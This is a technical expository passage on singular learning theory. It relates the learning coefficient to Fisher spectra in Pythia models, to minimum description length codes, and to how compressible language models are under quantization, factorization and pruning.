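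Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of about 15 dataset sizes. They estimated a capacity of 609 ± 560 for a fully connected network with 78,902 weights on the MNIST digits, and 5,805 ± 1,145 for a Wide-ResNet with 298,542 weights on the CIFAR-10 images. These are 0.8% and 1.9% of the number of weights, or about 1.5% and 3.9% of the d/2 baseline. The first error bar is nearly as large as the estimate. They fitted a curve that must level off at large N, which they chose because earlier polynomial fits had roughly that shape, so the fit is weak evidence that the capacity stops growing.

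The table below lists the values of these measures for the worked spectrum, doubled where necessary to put them on the scale of a parameter count. The scale in the first column is τr² for MacKay's sum, Nr² for the learning capacity and n/2π for the covering dimension.

| Scale | MacKay's sum (2λ̂) | Twice the learning capacity | Covering dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 19 | 11 | 77 |
| 10⁴ | 111 | 93 | 172 |
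| 10⁸ | 1,100 | 1,090 | 606 |
| Limit | 1,110 | 1,110 | 1,110 |

They agree only in the limit, and there only because this loss is quadratic in every direction.

Intrinsic dimension, a measure researchers use for fine-tuning, counts trained parameters and involves no eigenvalues. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) start from a pretrained language model and train only d numbers, which a fixed random projection maps to changes in all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning, so if ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. On MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, they found an intrinsic dimension of 207 for RoBERTa-Large and 1,608 for BERT-Base.

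The figure of 207 is for particular starting weights, a particular task and kind of projection, and a 90% threshold, and its definition involves no limit. It reflects how easily a random slice through the starting point hits an acceptable solution, whereas λ describes how the low-loss region narrows around a solution already found. Both depend on how many dimensions the good settings fill. If the good settings form an s-dimensional set in a space of D parameters, a random slice with fewer than D − s dimensions will almost surely miss it. If the loss also grows quadratically in every direction away from that set, D − s equals 2λ. But a tolerance as loose as 90% of the score admits many settings whose loss is too high to count toward λ, so 207 is not an estimate of 2λ for the fine-tuned model.

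### The Fisher spectrum of Pythia-1B

Maddox and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, since earlier work had found a few large ones and many near zero. This shortcut relies on a gap between the large and near-zero eigenvalues. Ji and colleagues checked for one in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints.

They treated each of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks as a separate component, and varied its parameters with the rest of the network frozen. A head has about 2.1 million parameters and an MLP block about 33.6 million. The inputs were strings of nested brackets, scored at the positions where the next token closes a bracket. They used the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and avoids sampling where the loss has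 a nonzero gradient. They measured each weight in units of the typical size of the weights in its matrix, and estimated the Fisher spectrum for all 22,176 pairs of component and checkpoint.

For τr² up to about 10, the estimate from the formula is proportional to τr², so it measures total curvature. Growth then slows, and between 10⁴ and 10⁶ the estimate rises about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr². It never levels off. Above 10⁶, growth speeds up again as the bulk of the spectrum comes into range, and the estimate rises by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 over the next two tenfold steps. The smallest eigenvalues detected are around 10⁻⁹.

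Fisher eigenvalues that sum to 0.1 are common for heads at the final checkpoint. If such a head's spectrum followed the median component, its estimate would be about 4 at τr² = 10², 140 at 10⁴ and 2,150 at 10⁶. The baseline d/2 is about a million. Noise does not explain the growth, since the four random probes for each spectrum typically differed by only 1.4% at 10⁶.

Ji and colleagues also measured how much of the estimate comes from quartic terms, using only perturbations that preserve the model's predictions. Among other limits, the KL divergence could be at most 0.02 nats and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points. At τr² = 10⁴, the median quartic correction was 0.032% of the estimate, and 90% of cases were below 0.33%. Within this region, the quadratic formula therefore gives almost all of the estimate. The quartic share grows with larger perturbations, reaching a median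 of 9.5% at r = 0.4, where many draws fall outside the region. The SGLD settings they tested move the weights even further, by several times their typical size.

Quartic directions can still matter for λ. Along a direction with no curvature, the quartic and higher terms determine the whole contribution, and they show up only at scales where the sampler can resolve them.

These results make it hard to speak of *the* effective dimension of a component. The limit 2λ exists, but the estimate never levels off over the measured range, so an estimate of 140 means little without the value of τr². The limit is also far out of reach. With r = 0.1, eigenvalues of 10⁻⁹ reach half their full contribution only at nβ = 10¹¹, which would require nearly three trillion examples at the recommended temperature.

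The choice of scale also affects which changes during training the estimate picks up. Ji and colleagues had separately identified 26 components that carry out the bracket task, and measured each component's importance by removing its output. Between checkpoints, changes in the importance of these 26 correlated with changes in total curvature (median rank correlation 0.56, after adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training step). The correlation with changes in the estimate at τr² = 10⁶ was only 0.09. They attribute this to components already doing the task growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which increases the curvature without adding new directions. For the other 118 components, the two correlations were similar, at 0.49 and 0.47.

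Adding up the estimates for separate components can overstate the estimate for the group. Ji and colleagues prove that for a quadratic loss, a group's estimate is never larger than the sum of its members' estimates. The eight heads in the first layer had an estimate of 3.90 together, but their separate estimates added up to 4.14, because some of their directions affect the output in the same way. All of these measurements come from one model and one artificial task, so other networks may have different spectra.

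### Temperature as resolution

The data may be part of the reason for such a long tail of small eigenvalues. Language contains a few very common patterns and a great many rare ones. If a direction in parameter space affects only the predictions for one pattern, its curvature is proportional to how often the pattern occurs. Suppose the curvature equals the frequency. At τr² = 10⁴, a pattern that makes up one token in a hundred adds 0.495 to the estimate, and one that makes up one token in a million adds 0.005, though each adds ½ to λ. More generally, Ji and colleagues state that if two input distributions give every input the same probability up to a bounded factor, the learning coefficient is the same for both, but finite estimates can differ.

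Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, work this out for sequence data. They decompose the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns linking contexts to continuations, ordered by size. One of the larger modes in their text data links certain two-token contexts to a closing parenthesis. For the simplest modes, pairs of tokens that occur only together, the size is the square root of the pair's probability. Dropping the modes below a cutoff size gives a simplified distribution and a corresponding simplified loss.

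Their main theorem limits how much this simplification can change an LLC estimate, assuming that the dropped modes barely affect the model's loss and gradients near the trained parameters. If dropping them changes the loss by at most B, that shifts the estimate by at most 2nβB, and a second term bounds the effect of the change in gradients. With B = 0.01, the first bound is 0.2 at nβ = 10 and 20 at nβ = 1,000. At low nβ, therefore, the estimate is nearly the same as if the rare patterns did not exist. At higher nβ, fewer modes can be dropped without a visible effect, which is why Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as setting the resolution.

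They also use the result to suggest why samplers give sensible estimates for language models, whose parameters are probably not at a minimum of the population loss. The parameters may be at, or closer to, a minimum of the simplified loss that contains only the patterns the model has learned. They offer this as a plausible explanation, without proof.

The theorem requires the largest curvature near the trained parameters, multiplied by nβ, to be smaller than γ. By the soft-count formula, it therefore covers only settings at which every quadratic direction adds less than ¼, half of its full contribution. At the settings Chen and Murfet report for Pythia-6.9B, nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the curvature must stay below 30. They found no published curvatures for large transformers, but cite a value of 150 for a small trained ResNet. A direction with that curvature would add 0.42 at the Pythia settings.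 They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120 but lower the contribution of every direction.

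## Description length: what λ log n measures

Under the volume law, each halving of the loss tolerance adds about λ bits to the model's description. The length of that description therefore depends on the tolerance, which we can choose using the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Jorma Rissanen introduced this principle in 1978, and according to it, the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of that data (Grünwald and Roos, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). A more precise model shortens the description of the data but takes longer to state, so the best tolerance minimizes the sum of the two lengths. With n data points, this tolerance is of order 1/n, and the model's description length is about λ log n.

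### The cost of a regular model

In a two-part code, a sender transmits data to a receiver by first stating one distribution from the model, then sending the data encoded with that distribution. Both know the architecture and the allowed range of its parameters. Encoding data x with distribution p takes length −log p(x), so the second part's length is n times the empirical loss. For the first part, sender and receiver agree beforehand on a probability for each candidate distribution, and stating a candidate takes minus the logarithm of its probability. These probabilities can add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Natural logarithms give lengths in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

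The redundancy of the code is how much longer the message is than it would be if the sender and receiver already knew the true distribution. It includes the length needed to state the model and the extra length needed to encode the data because the stated model is slightly wrong.

Suppose the sender has flipped a coin 10,000 times and got heads about half the time. The sender states the probability of heads as a value on an evenly spaced grid. With spacing s there are about 1/s values, so stating one costs log(1/s) nats. Rounding to the grid makes the second part longer. An error of δ adds about n·I·δ²/2, where I is the Fisher information, which is 4 for a fair coin. The average of δ² is s²/12, so the total cost is

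log(1/s) + n·I·s²/24.

The minimum is at s = √(12/(nI)), or 0.017. The grid then has about 58 values, so stating one of them takes 5.9 bits, and rounding adds half a nat, or 0.7 bits. Stating the exact number of heads would take 13.3 bits and save only the 0.7 bits that rounding adds.

The best spacing is proportional to 1/√n. The excess loss per flip grows with the square of the error, so this spacing keeps it at about 1/n and the total over n flips stays constant. With a hundred times as many flips, the grid should be ten times finer, which takes 3.3 more bits. Each parameter of a regular model therefore adds ½ log n to the description length, and d parameters add (d/2) log n. Grünwald and Roos show that several other codes used in MDL have the same leading term.

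For a singular model, a grid over the parameters makes the code longer than necessary. In y = a·b·x, settings with the same product a·b have separate grid points, although the receiver would decode the data identically with any of them. Encoding the two parameters on the grid takes a code of length log n, while λ log n is only ½ log n when the true slope is not zero.

### A code based on parameter volume

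Urdshals and colleagues avoid this waste by encoding distributions instead of parameters. For a tolerance ε, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions from the model such that every distribution in the model has a KL divergence of at most ε from some entry.

They then give each entry a code length based on its share of the parameter space W. The code length is log(Vol(W)/V(p*)), where V(p*) is the volume of settings whose distribution is within ε of entry p*. An entry whose settings fill a thousandth of the space gets a code of about 10 bits, and one whose settings fill a millionth gets about 20. The regions around neighboring entries can overlap, so the shares may add up to more than 1. Urdshals and colleagues note that a careful choice of entries makes this excess small. If no setting belongs to more than k regions, dividing every share by k also brings the sum to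 at most 1, and adds log k to each code length.

To send the data, the sender finds the distribution in the model that fits it best, states the nearest entry on the list, and encodes the data with that entry. The redundancy is

log(Vol(W)/V(p*)) + Σ log(q(x_i)/p*(x_i)),

where q is the true distribution and the sum runs over the n data points.

We now set ε = a/n for some constant a. The best-fitting distribution is about 1/n away from q, because n data points cannot determine q more precisely, and the nearest entry is at most a/n further away. The second term is therefore about n times 1/n, which stays bounded as n grows. A finer list would lengthen the first term and shorten the second by at most a constant. A coarser list, with tolerance g/n where g grows with n, would make the second term grow like g and shorten the first by only about λ log g.

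For ε = c/n, the total is roughly c + λ log(n/c), which is smallest at c = λ. So the best tolerance is about λ/n, and rounding adds about λ nats. This agrees with the coin example, where λ is ½ and rounding added half a nat.

The last step is to find the volume around p*, which depends on the data. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the region around p* contains the settings within ε of q and is itself contained in a somewhat larger region around q, once its tolerance is widened by a constant factor. The volume law then applies, and at ε = a/n it gives

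R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability.

The sender and receiver use the same code for every q in the model without knowing λ in advance. In a regular model, the leading term of the extra code length is (d/2) log n for every q, but in a singular model it depends on q, as in the 10-10-10 linear network.

The λ in the theorem is the global learning coefficient, because V(p*) includes every setting in W that gives nearly the same distribution. For the 10-10-10 network with the rank-2 target, the sender's code length is therefore based on λ = 42, even if training ended at the minimum with B = I, where the LLC is 50. To get the LLC instead, W would have to be a small ball around the trained parameters. The theorem still applies if the ball contains settings that give q exactly, but the sender and receiver would have to agree on the ball beforehand. Urdshals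 and colleagues give only an informal argument for the local case, which they use to predict how coarsely one can round a network's weights.

### The assumptions and their cost for language models

The λ log n formula for redundancy assumes that the model contains the true distribution q, but no language model reproduces the distribution of human text exactly. If the best setting has a KL divergence of K from q, the redundancy also includes nK, which grows much faster than log n. With K = 0.001 nats per data point and a million points, the extra term is 1,443 bits. The free energy expansion covers this case if the model has relatively finite variance. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, note that this condition requires all the best settings to give the same distribution, so it fails when two different distributions tie for best.

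The derivation assumes that data points are independent, but successive words in a text are not. Urdshals and colleagues call this a "severe theoretical weakness" for language, and suggest treating each chunk of text that fills the context window as one data point. This is reasonable for pretraining if the chunks are shuffled, but it reduces n. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a million tokens make only 488 data points, and for λ = 42 the leading term falls from 837 bits to 375. If the tokens were independent, both counts would describe the same message, and the 462-bit difference would be in the bounded term. The argument for using chunks also doesn't extend to what a model learns in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or to tests of how it continues a long prompt.

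Urdshals and colleagues assume for convenience that the set of possible data points is finite, as it is for tokens. They see no fundamental obstacle to dropping this assumption.

The proof assumes that every probability is above some fixed positive floor δ, so that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. KL(q‖p) then lies between ½‖p − q‖² and ‖p − q‖²/(2δ). The floor can be at most one over the number of possible outcomes, so 1/δ is at least 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If each data point is a chunk of 2,048 such tokens, 1/δ is at least 10^9,623.

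The proof's constants grow with 1/δ, so the bounds on the volume around p* can differ by λ times the logarithm of 1/δ or more. For chunks this logarithm is about 22,000, while log n for a million data points is 13.8. The theorem still holds as n goes to infinity, but for a realistic n the proof gives no useful bound on the code length. The true gap may be far smaller than the proof allows.

The proof also needs a bounded parameter space and a loss that is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU units have a kink at zero, so networks that use them don't meet the second condition.

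### How many bits

For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is 19.9, so each unit of λ adds about 20 bits to the leading term. The 10-10-10 network with a rank-2 target has λ = 42, so its leading term is 837 bits. A regular model that also has 200 parameters has λ = 100 and a leading term of 1,993 bits.

Storing the 200 weights as 32-bit numbers would take 6,400 bits. The theorem proves that a suitable code exists, not that anyone can shrink the file to 837 bits. For a large network, nobody could write out the list of distributions that the code relies on. The 837 bits also exclude the architecture and the parameter range, which the sender and receiver already share. They state the distribution as precisely as a million data points justify, so the number rises to 1,256 bits for a billion points, while the weight file stays the same size.

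The leading term also omits constants, which can be large at any n that occurs in practice. For the Bayesian code of a regular model, Grünwald and Roos give the whole expression. The cost of the model is

(d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I − log w,

where I is the Fisher information matrix and w is the prior density, both at the best-fitting setting. For 200 parameters and a million data points, dividing n by 2π reduces the cost from 1,993 bits to 1,728. If all 200 eigenvalues of I are 100, the second term adds 664 bits. If the prior spreads each parameter evenly over an interval of length 20, the third adds 864. The three changes together bring the total to 3,256 bits.

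In a singular model, the log log term can matter as well. For m = 2, it subtracts 3.8 bits at a million data points. That would be negligible next to 837 bits, but it is 38% of the leading term for the a·b·x model with a true slope of zero. The bounded term has no such simple formula. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) writes it as a random quantity that varies between datasets of the same size.

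Because of the constants, a lower λ doesn't guarantee a shorter message. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, and one has a λ that is lower by 10 but a constant that is higher by 500 bits. At a million data points, the lower λ saves about 199 bits. That solution gives the shorter message only when n is above 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ data points.

### Fit against complexity

The free energy's tradeoff between loss and λ also applies to message length. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 nats lower than solution B's, and its λ is 10 higher. Solution A then takes 10 log n more nats to state but saves 0.001·n nats on the data.

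| Data points | Saved on the data (nats) | Extra cost of the model (nats) | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | B |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | tie |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | A |

Solution A therefore gives the shorter message only above about 117,000 samples. This threshold depends on the constants and rises to about 170,000 if A's constant is 50 nats higher.

Urdshals and colleagues describe the λ log n term as extra message length that the sender transmits at the start and makes up for by sending more data. In a regular model, where every minimum has the same λ, only the constants can offset a difference in loss. The theorem about the two-part code doesn't cover solution B, whose loss is above the minimum, so the comparison relies on the local free energy expansion and its assumptions.

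### The free energy as a code length

The Bayesian free energy F_n = −log Z_n is the length of a message that encodes the whole dataset using a single distribution. This distribution is the average of the model's distributions over the prior, and Z_n is the probability it assigns to the data. The sender never states a parameter setting, so the message has only one part. By Watanabe's expansion, the leading complexity term of its length is λ log n, the same as in the redundancy of the two-part code.

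The one-part message is a little shorter because the Bayesian average includes every setting that fits the data, while a two-part code uses only one setting from the grid. For the coin, the formula above gives 6.3 bits with a uniform prior, compared with 6.6 for the grid.

One can also send the same message one data point at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. For a Bayesian learner whose model contains the true distribution, the average excess loss on the next point after k points is about λ/k. Summing this over k from 1 to n gives about λ log n. With λ = 42, the excess is 0.042 nats after a thousand points and 0.000042 after a million, and by this formula the first thousand points account for half of the total excess over a million. The loss on the next point is the difference between two successive free energies, so the constant term doesn't affect it, as *Mathematical Theory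 of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes. Predicting how a Bayesian learner generalizes therefore doesn't require the constants, although comparing solutions by message length does.

Troiani and Murfet turned the Bayesian average into a single computer program. It uses random bits to pick a region of parameter space and generates data from the center of the region. At step t it narrows the region until the choice of setting within it changes the log probability of the next data point by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 over any number of steps, so the program's probability for a dataset is within a factor of about 5 of Z_n, a difference of at most 2.4 bits in code length. Unlike the list with tolerance a/n, the program doesn't need n as an input.

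This puts an upper bound on message length under a much more general code, the Solomonoff distribution, which weights every possible program by its length. The bound has the same λ log n term plus a constant that includes the length of the program specifying the architecture and the prior. A shorter program may exist, and the bound doesn't limit how much shorter the message could be. The upper bound alone therefore doesn't show whether a low λ means that the function itself is simple.

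### Earlier codes for neural networks

Researchers measured the description length of neural networks long before anyone applied singular learning theory to it. Their measurements depend on particular codes, datasets and training methods, so they aren't estimates of λ log n.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) adds Gaussian noise to each weight and trains the noise level of each one along with the weights. A weight whose exact value doesn't matter becomes very noisy and takes almost no bits to send. The description length of a noisy weight is the KL divergence between its distribution after training and a prior that the sender and receiver share. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.6 bits, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation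 1 takes none.

The "bits back" argument justifies this code length. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value for the weight and sends it in full. Once the receiver has all the data, they can rerun the training, recover the noise distribution, and work out which random bits the sender used. Since those bits could have carried another message, they don't count towards the code length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990.

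Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. Their method's squared error on the test set, relative to always guessing the mean, was 0.286, compared with 0.317 for ordinary weight decay and 0.967 without a penalty on the weights. However, the shortest message came from a network in which every weight except the output bias had the same value. That network had a relative error of about 1.0, no better than guessing the mean. They called this result a "serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights.

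Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, came closer to the volume law. They looked for the largest box around the trained weights in which the error stays below a fixed tolerance, and took minus the logarithm of the box's volume as the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Their training method adds an approximation of this number to the loss. In a classification task with 200 noisy training points, it gave a lower test error than ordinary training in all ten paired runs. They reported prediction errors, not message lengths. The journal article *Flat Minima* (1997) gives the full method.

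Both methods treat the weights separately, so they can overestimate the description length when a change in one weight can offset a change in another. For the loss (u + v)², which has λ = ½, the low-loss region is a diagonal strip. The largest axis-aligned box that fits in the strip has area ε. Each halving of the tolerance ε therefore adds one bit to the description of the box but only half a bit to that of the strip. Independent noise has the same problem, since u and v must both be precise. Hinton and van Camp noted that their description length overestimates the information in the weights if the noise is correlated. The box also corresponds to a single tolerance, so its volume depends on the constants as well as the exponent.

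Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, computed the total number of bits needed to send the labels of two image datasets to someone who already has the images. The first row below gives the number of bits needed without any model.

| Code | MNIST, 60,000 labels (kbits) | CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
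| Two-part, compressed weights | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
| Variational (noisy weights) | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The figures for the two-part codes include only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. In the prequential code, the sender trains the network on the labels sent so far, uses it to encode the next block, and then retrains. The receiver can do the same training, so the sender doesn't need to send the weights.

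A file of 428,000 kbits at 32 bits per weight holds about 13 million weights. For a network of that size, the regular formula (d/2) log n gives a description length of about 104,000 kbits, over 600 times the length needed to send the labels with no model. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of the conditions for that formula. The prequential result shows that a deep network can compress the labels, but its 45.3 kbits includes the remaining misfit, the constants and the effects of the training method. It is also a total for one dataset size, so it does not give λ, which describes how the redundancy grows with log n.

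Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to isolate the model's share of the prequential code length by subtracting the code length of the labels under the final trained network. They call the difference the regret. For networks that fit the training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret correlated with generalization error at above 0.9.

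Their description length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces when the labels vary. Urdshals and colleagues base theirs on volume in parameter space. A solution that training often reaches, but that has only a small region around it, can therefore have a short description under the first measure and a long one under the second.

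## Compressibility: what the coefficient predicts about quantization and pruning

Nobody can write out the two-part code for a large network, but engineers compress networks with cruder methods. The most common is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that λ determines how coarse this rounding can be. Their argument does not correctly predict how many bits a weight needs, but in experiments on language models they found a strong correlation between LLC estimates and resistance to compression. Training time could explain much of this correlation.

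### The bits-per-weight formula

Suppose we round the weights to a grid with spacing h, so that each grid point stands for a cell of volume about h^d. Rounding is safe if the cell around the trained weights w* lies entirely inside the region where the excess loss is at most ε. This is hard to check, so Urdshals and colleagues require only that the cell's volume be no larger than the region's: h^d ≤ V(ε). They then substitute the volume law, drop its constant, and take the number of levels per weight to be proportional to 1/h. The result is

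bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

plus a small correction from the multiplicity. For a regular model this is ½ log₂(1/ε), which agrees with the coin example, where the best spacing was proportional to the square root of the tolerance. For a singular model λ/d is smaller, so fewer bits should be enough.

### Volume is not containment

A cell can have a smaller volume than the low-loss region and still stick out of it. For the diagonal strip of the loss (u + v)², λ is ½, so the formula allows a spacing of ε^(1/4), which is 0.1 when the tolerance ε is 0.0001. In the strip, u + v is within 0.01 of zero, but a square cell of side 0.1 centered on a minimum has a corner where u + v is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The whole cell fits only if the spacing is at most 0.01, which takes 6.6 bits per weight instead of 3.3.

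The volume condition does bear on the best possible rounding. If we place a grid at random, the average number of grid points in a region is the region's volume divided by the volume of a grid cell. So when the two volumes are equal, the low-loss region contains one grid point on average, though a particular grid may miss it. For example, with u and v between −1 and 1, a grid of spacing 0.1 has a row of about 20 points inside the strip one time in five, and no points there otherwise. Even when a low-loss grid point exists, finding it could mean searching a number of candidates that grows exponentially with d.

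Ordinary rounding moves each weight to the nearest allowed value without searching the alternatives, so the errors are roughly independent. By the same calculation as for the coin, a loss that is quadratic over that distance rises by h²T/24 on average, where T is the total curvature (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues). The spacing h that just meets the tolerance ε is therefore √(24ε/T), and each halving of ε adds half a bit per weight, whatever λ is.

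If a network has a million weights and its loss has a curvature of 1 along 1,000 directions and zero along the others, λ is 500. By the formula, each halving of ε then requires 0.0005 more bits per weight. Ordinary rounding requires 0.5 more bits per weight, a thousand times as many, because every weight has to use the finer grid.

The total curvature also depends on the coordinates, while λ does not. *HeRo-Q* (2026), a quantization method for language models, treats the loss around a trained model as an extremely elongated ellipsoid, very steep in a tiny number of directions and flat in most. Before rounding, it rescales and rotates the weights to soften the steep directions. This transformation changes how many bits the rounding needs, but it leaves λ unchanged because it is invertible.

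Rounding that uses curvature can still miss good grid points. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) constructs a two-weight loss for which using the Hessian to choose a grid point leads out of the low-loss basin, even though a nearby grid point lies inside it. The loss at the chosen point can be arbitrarily larger than at the nearby one.

### The Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They took checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable after that point.

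Their quantization scheme clips every weight to the range from −m to m and rounds it to the nearest of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values, which include 0 and ±m. For each n_q, they searched for the m that gave the quantized model the lowest loss. The critical quantization level n_q* is the smallest n_q that keeps the loss increase within ε. They set ε to 0.5 nats per token, because the curves of loss against n_q bend sharply at about that point. Other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape.

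For each model, n_q* rose with the LLC estimate. The relationship was close to linear over a large share of the checkpoints, with R² (the fraction of the variance that the fitted line explains) of at least 0.98. However, each fit leaves out some checkpoints, drawn as transparent points, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. Step 90,000 is missing for the 14M and 70M models because the quantization algorithm failed there. The high R² therefore shows that the relationship is nearly linear over a stretch of each model's checkpoints, but doesn't establish that it is linear throughout training.

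They also tried a cruder scheme that sets m to the largest absolute weight. The critical level still rose with the LLC estimate, but the linear fits were worse. They suggest that searching for the best m may probe the loss near w* more accurately.

### What the formula allows at a tolerance of 0.5

A loss increase of 0.5 nats is large. It cuts the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by 39%. The volume law describes the limit as ε goes to zero, and it is not guaranteed to hold for an increase this large.

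At a tolerance of ε = 1/2, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, which is at most half a bit. The quantization scheme cannot go that low, because its coarsest grid (n_q = 4, which allows only the values −m, 0 and m) counts as two bits. At a tolerance of 1, the formula gives zero bits for every network.

The missing bits come from the constants that the argument drops. Suppose a million weights lie between −1 and 1, and the loss has curvature 1 in every direction. For a loss tolerance of 0.5, ordinary rounding needs a spacing of 0.0035, or 577 levels, which takes 9.2 bits per weight. The formula accounts for half a bit of this. The rest depends on the range of the weights, their number and the curvature. So the formula gives some reason to expect n_q* to rise with λ if these constants stay fixed, but it can't predict the value of n_q*.

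Even the trend is far steeper than the formula allows. At ε = 0.5, n_q* doubles only if λ rises by d, but λ can be at most d/2. The LLC estimates for the Pythia models are only in the hundreds, and for the 14M model, a rise of 300 in λ would raise n_q* by 0.0015%.

The shape of the relationship doesn't match either. The formula makes the logarithm of n_q* linear in λ, but the plots show a straight line for n_q* itself. The fits can't distinguish the two relationships. If the logarithm were exactly linear and n_q* doubled over the fitted checkpoints, a straight line through n_q* would still have an R² of about 0.99. A straight line would fit about as well if n_q* followed a square-root curve, even if the LLC estimate quadrupled.

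The total curvature T would produce such a square-root curve. With ordinary rounding, n_q* is proportional to √T for a fixed range of weights. By the formula for quadratic losses, λ̂ is proportional to T when the curvatures are low enough, which means well below 10 at the Pythia settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 300. So n_q* and λ̂ could rise together because both depend on total curvature, even if neither measures the exponent λ. This argument is rough because the sampler moves far from w*. An estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled weights have a loss 3.3 nats higher than w* on average, and the quadratic approximation is doubtful at that distance.

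The bits-per-weight argument starts from the volume V(ε), which one could also measure directly, without λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this for several networks. For Pythia-31M, it estimates the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution lands within 0.01 nats of KL divergence from the trained model. This tolerance is fifty times smaller than the one in the quantization experiment, and the estimate includes the constant.

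### Factorization, noise and pruning

Urdshals and colleagues also compressed the models by factorization. They split weight matrices into products of smaller matrices, keeping only the largest singular values. Keeping 100 singular values of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix reduces its parameters from a million to 200,100. They skipped the first and last layers and never factorized two consecutive layers. They measured compressibility as the fraction of the model's parameters that remained when the loss had risen by 0.5 nats.

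This fraction mostly rose with the LLC estimate, so models with higher estimates were harder to factorize. In the 6.9B model, however, the critical fraction stopped rising late in training. Urdshals and colleagues point out that the model's loss curves at that stage bend at an increase of 1 to 1.5 nats, so 0.5 nats may be the wrong threshold. In the smallest models, the fraction is always close to 1 because most of the parameters are in the embedding matrices, which the method doesn't factorize.

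When Gaussian noise was added to each weight in proportion to its size, the amount needed to raise the loss by 0.5 nats mostly fell as the LLC estimate rose, as expected. The pattern was more complicated when every weight got noise of the same size. Urdshals and colleagues think changes in the size of the weights during training probably affect this pattern.

The result for equal-sized noise also counts against the simplest curvature explanation, that λ̂ is proportional to T. For a quadratic loss, noise of standard deviation σ raises the loss by σ²T/2 on average, so the critical σ is √(2ε/T) and would fall steadily as λ̂ rose. Either λ̂ measures something else as well, or the quadratic approximation fails at 0.5 nats.

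For pruning, they set the weight matrices of randomly chosen attention heads to zero, retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, and took the lowest training loss during retraining. The curves of loss against the number of remaining heads were so irregular that they didn't plot pruning against the LLC estimate. The test is also further from the theory than the others, because removing a whole head changes the weights a lot and retraining moves the model away from the solution whose LLC they estimated. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that the LLC predicts how much a model can be pruned.

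### Precision scaling laws

Two other groups studied quantization without using the LLC and also found that more training data makes a model harder to quantize. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and quantized them afterwards. With N parameters, D training tokens and P bits per weight, the loss increase was roughly proportional to

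D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59).

The fit had an R² of 0.97, and two other quantization methods showed the same trend. At the same amount of training data, quantization raised the loss less for larger models. For a small model quantized to few bits, further training could raise the loss after quantization. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on more data stores more information in its weights, so rounding them does more harm.

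*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) quantized Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters to 2, 3 and 4 bits, using 20 checkpoints of each model up to step 98,000. It used GPTQ, a standard method that chooses the rounding to preserve each layer's output. The fitted loss increase was proportional to D^0.53/(N^0.23 P^5.5), where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits. The trend was almost identical on a second test dataset and with two other quantization methods.

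These laws allow a direct check of the bits-per-weight formula, which implies that each extra bit per weight divides the loss increase by 2^(d/λ). This factor is about 5.4 in the fit by Kumar and colleagues, and 4.9 in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* when going from 3 bits to 4. Under the formula, these factors would put λ at 0.41d and 0.44d. But the LLC estimates for the Pythia models are less than 0.0001d, which would imply a factor of more than 2^10,000 per bit.

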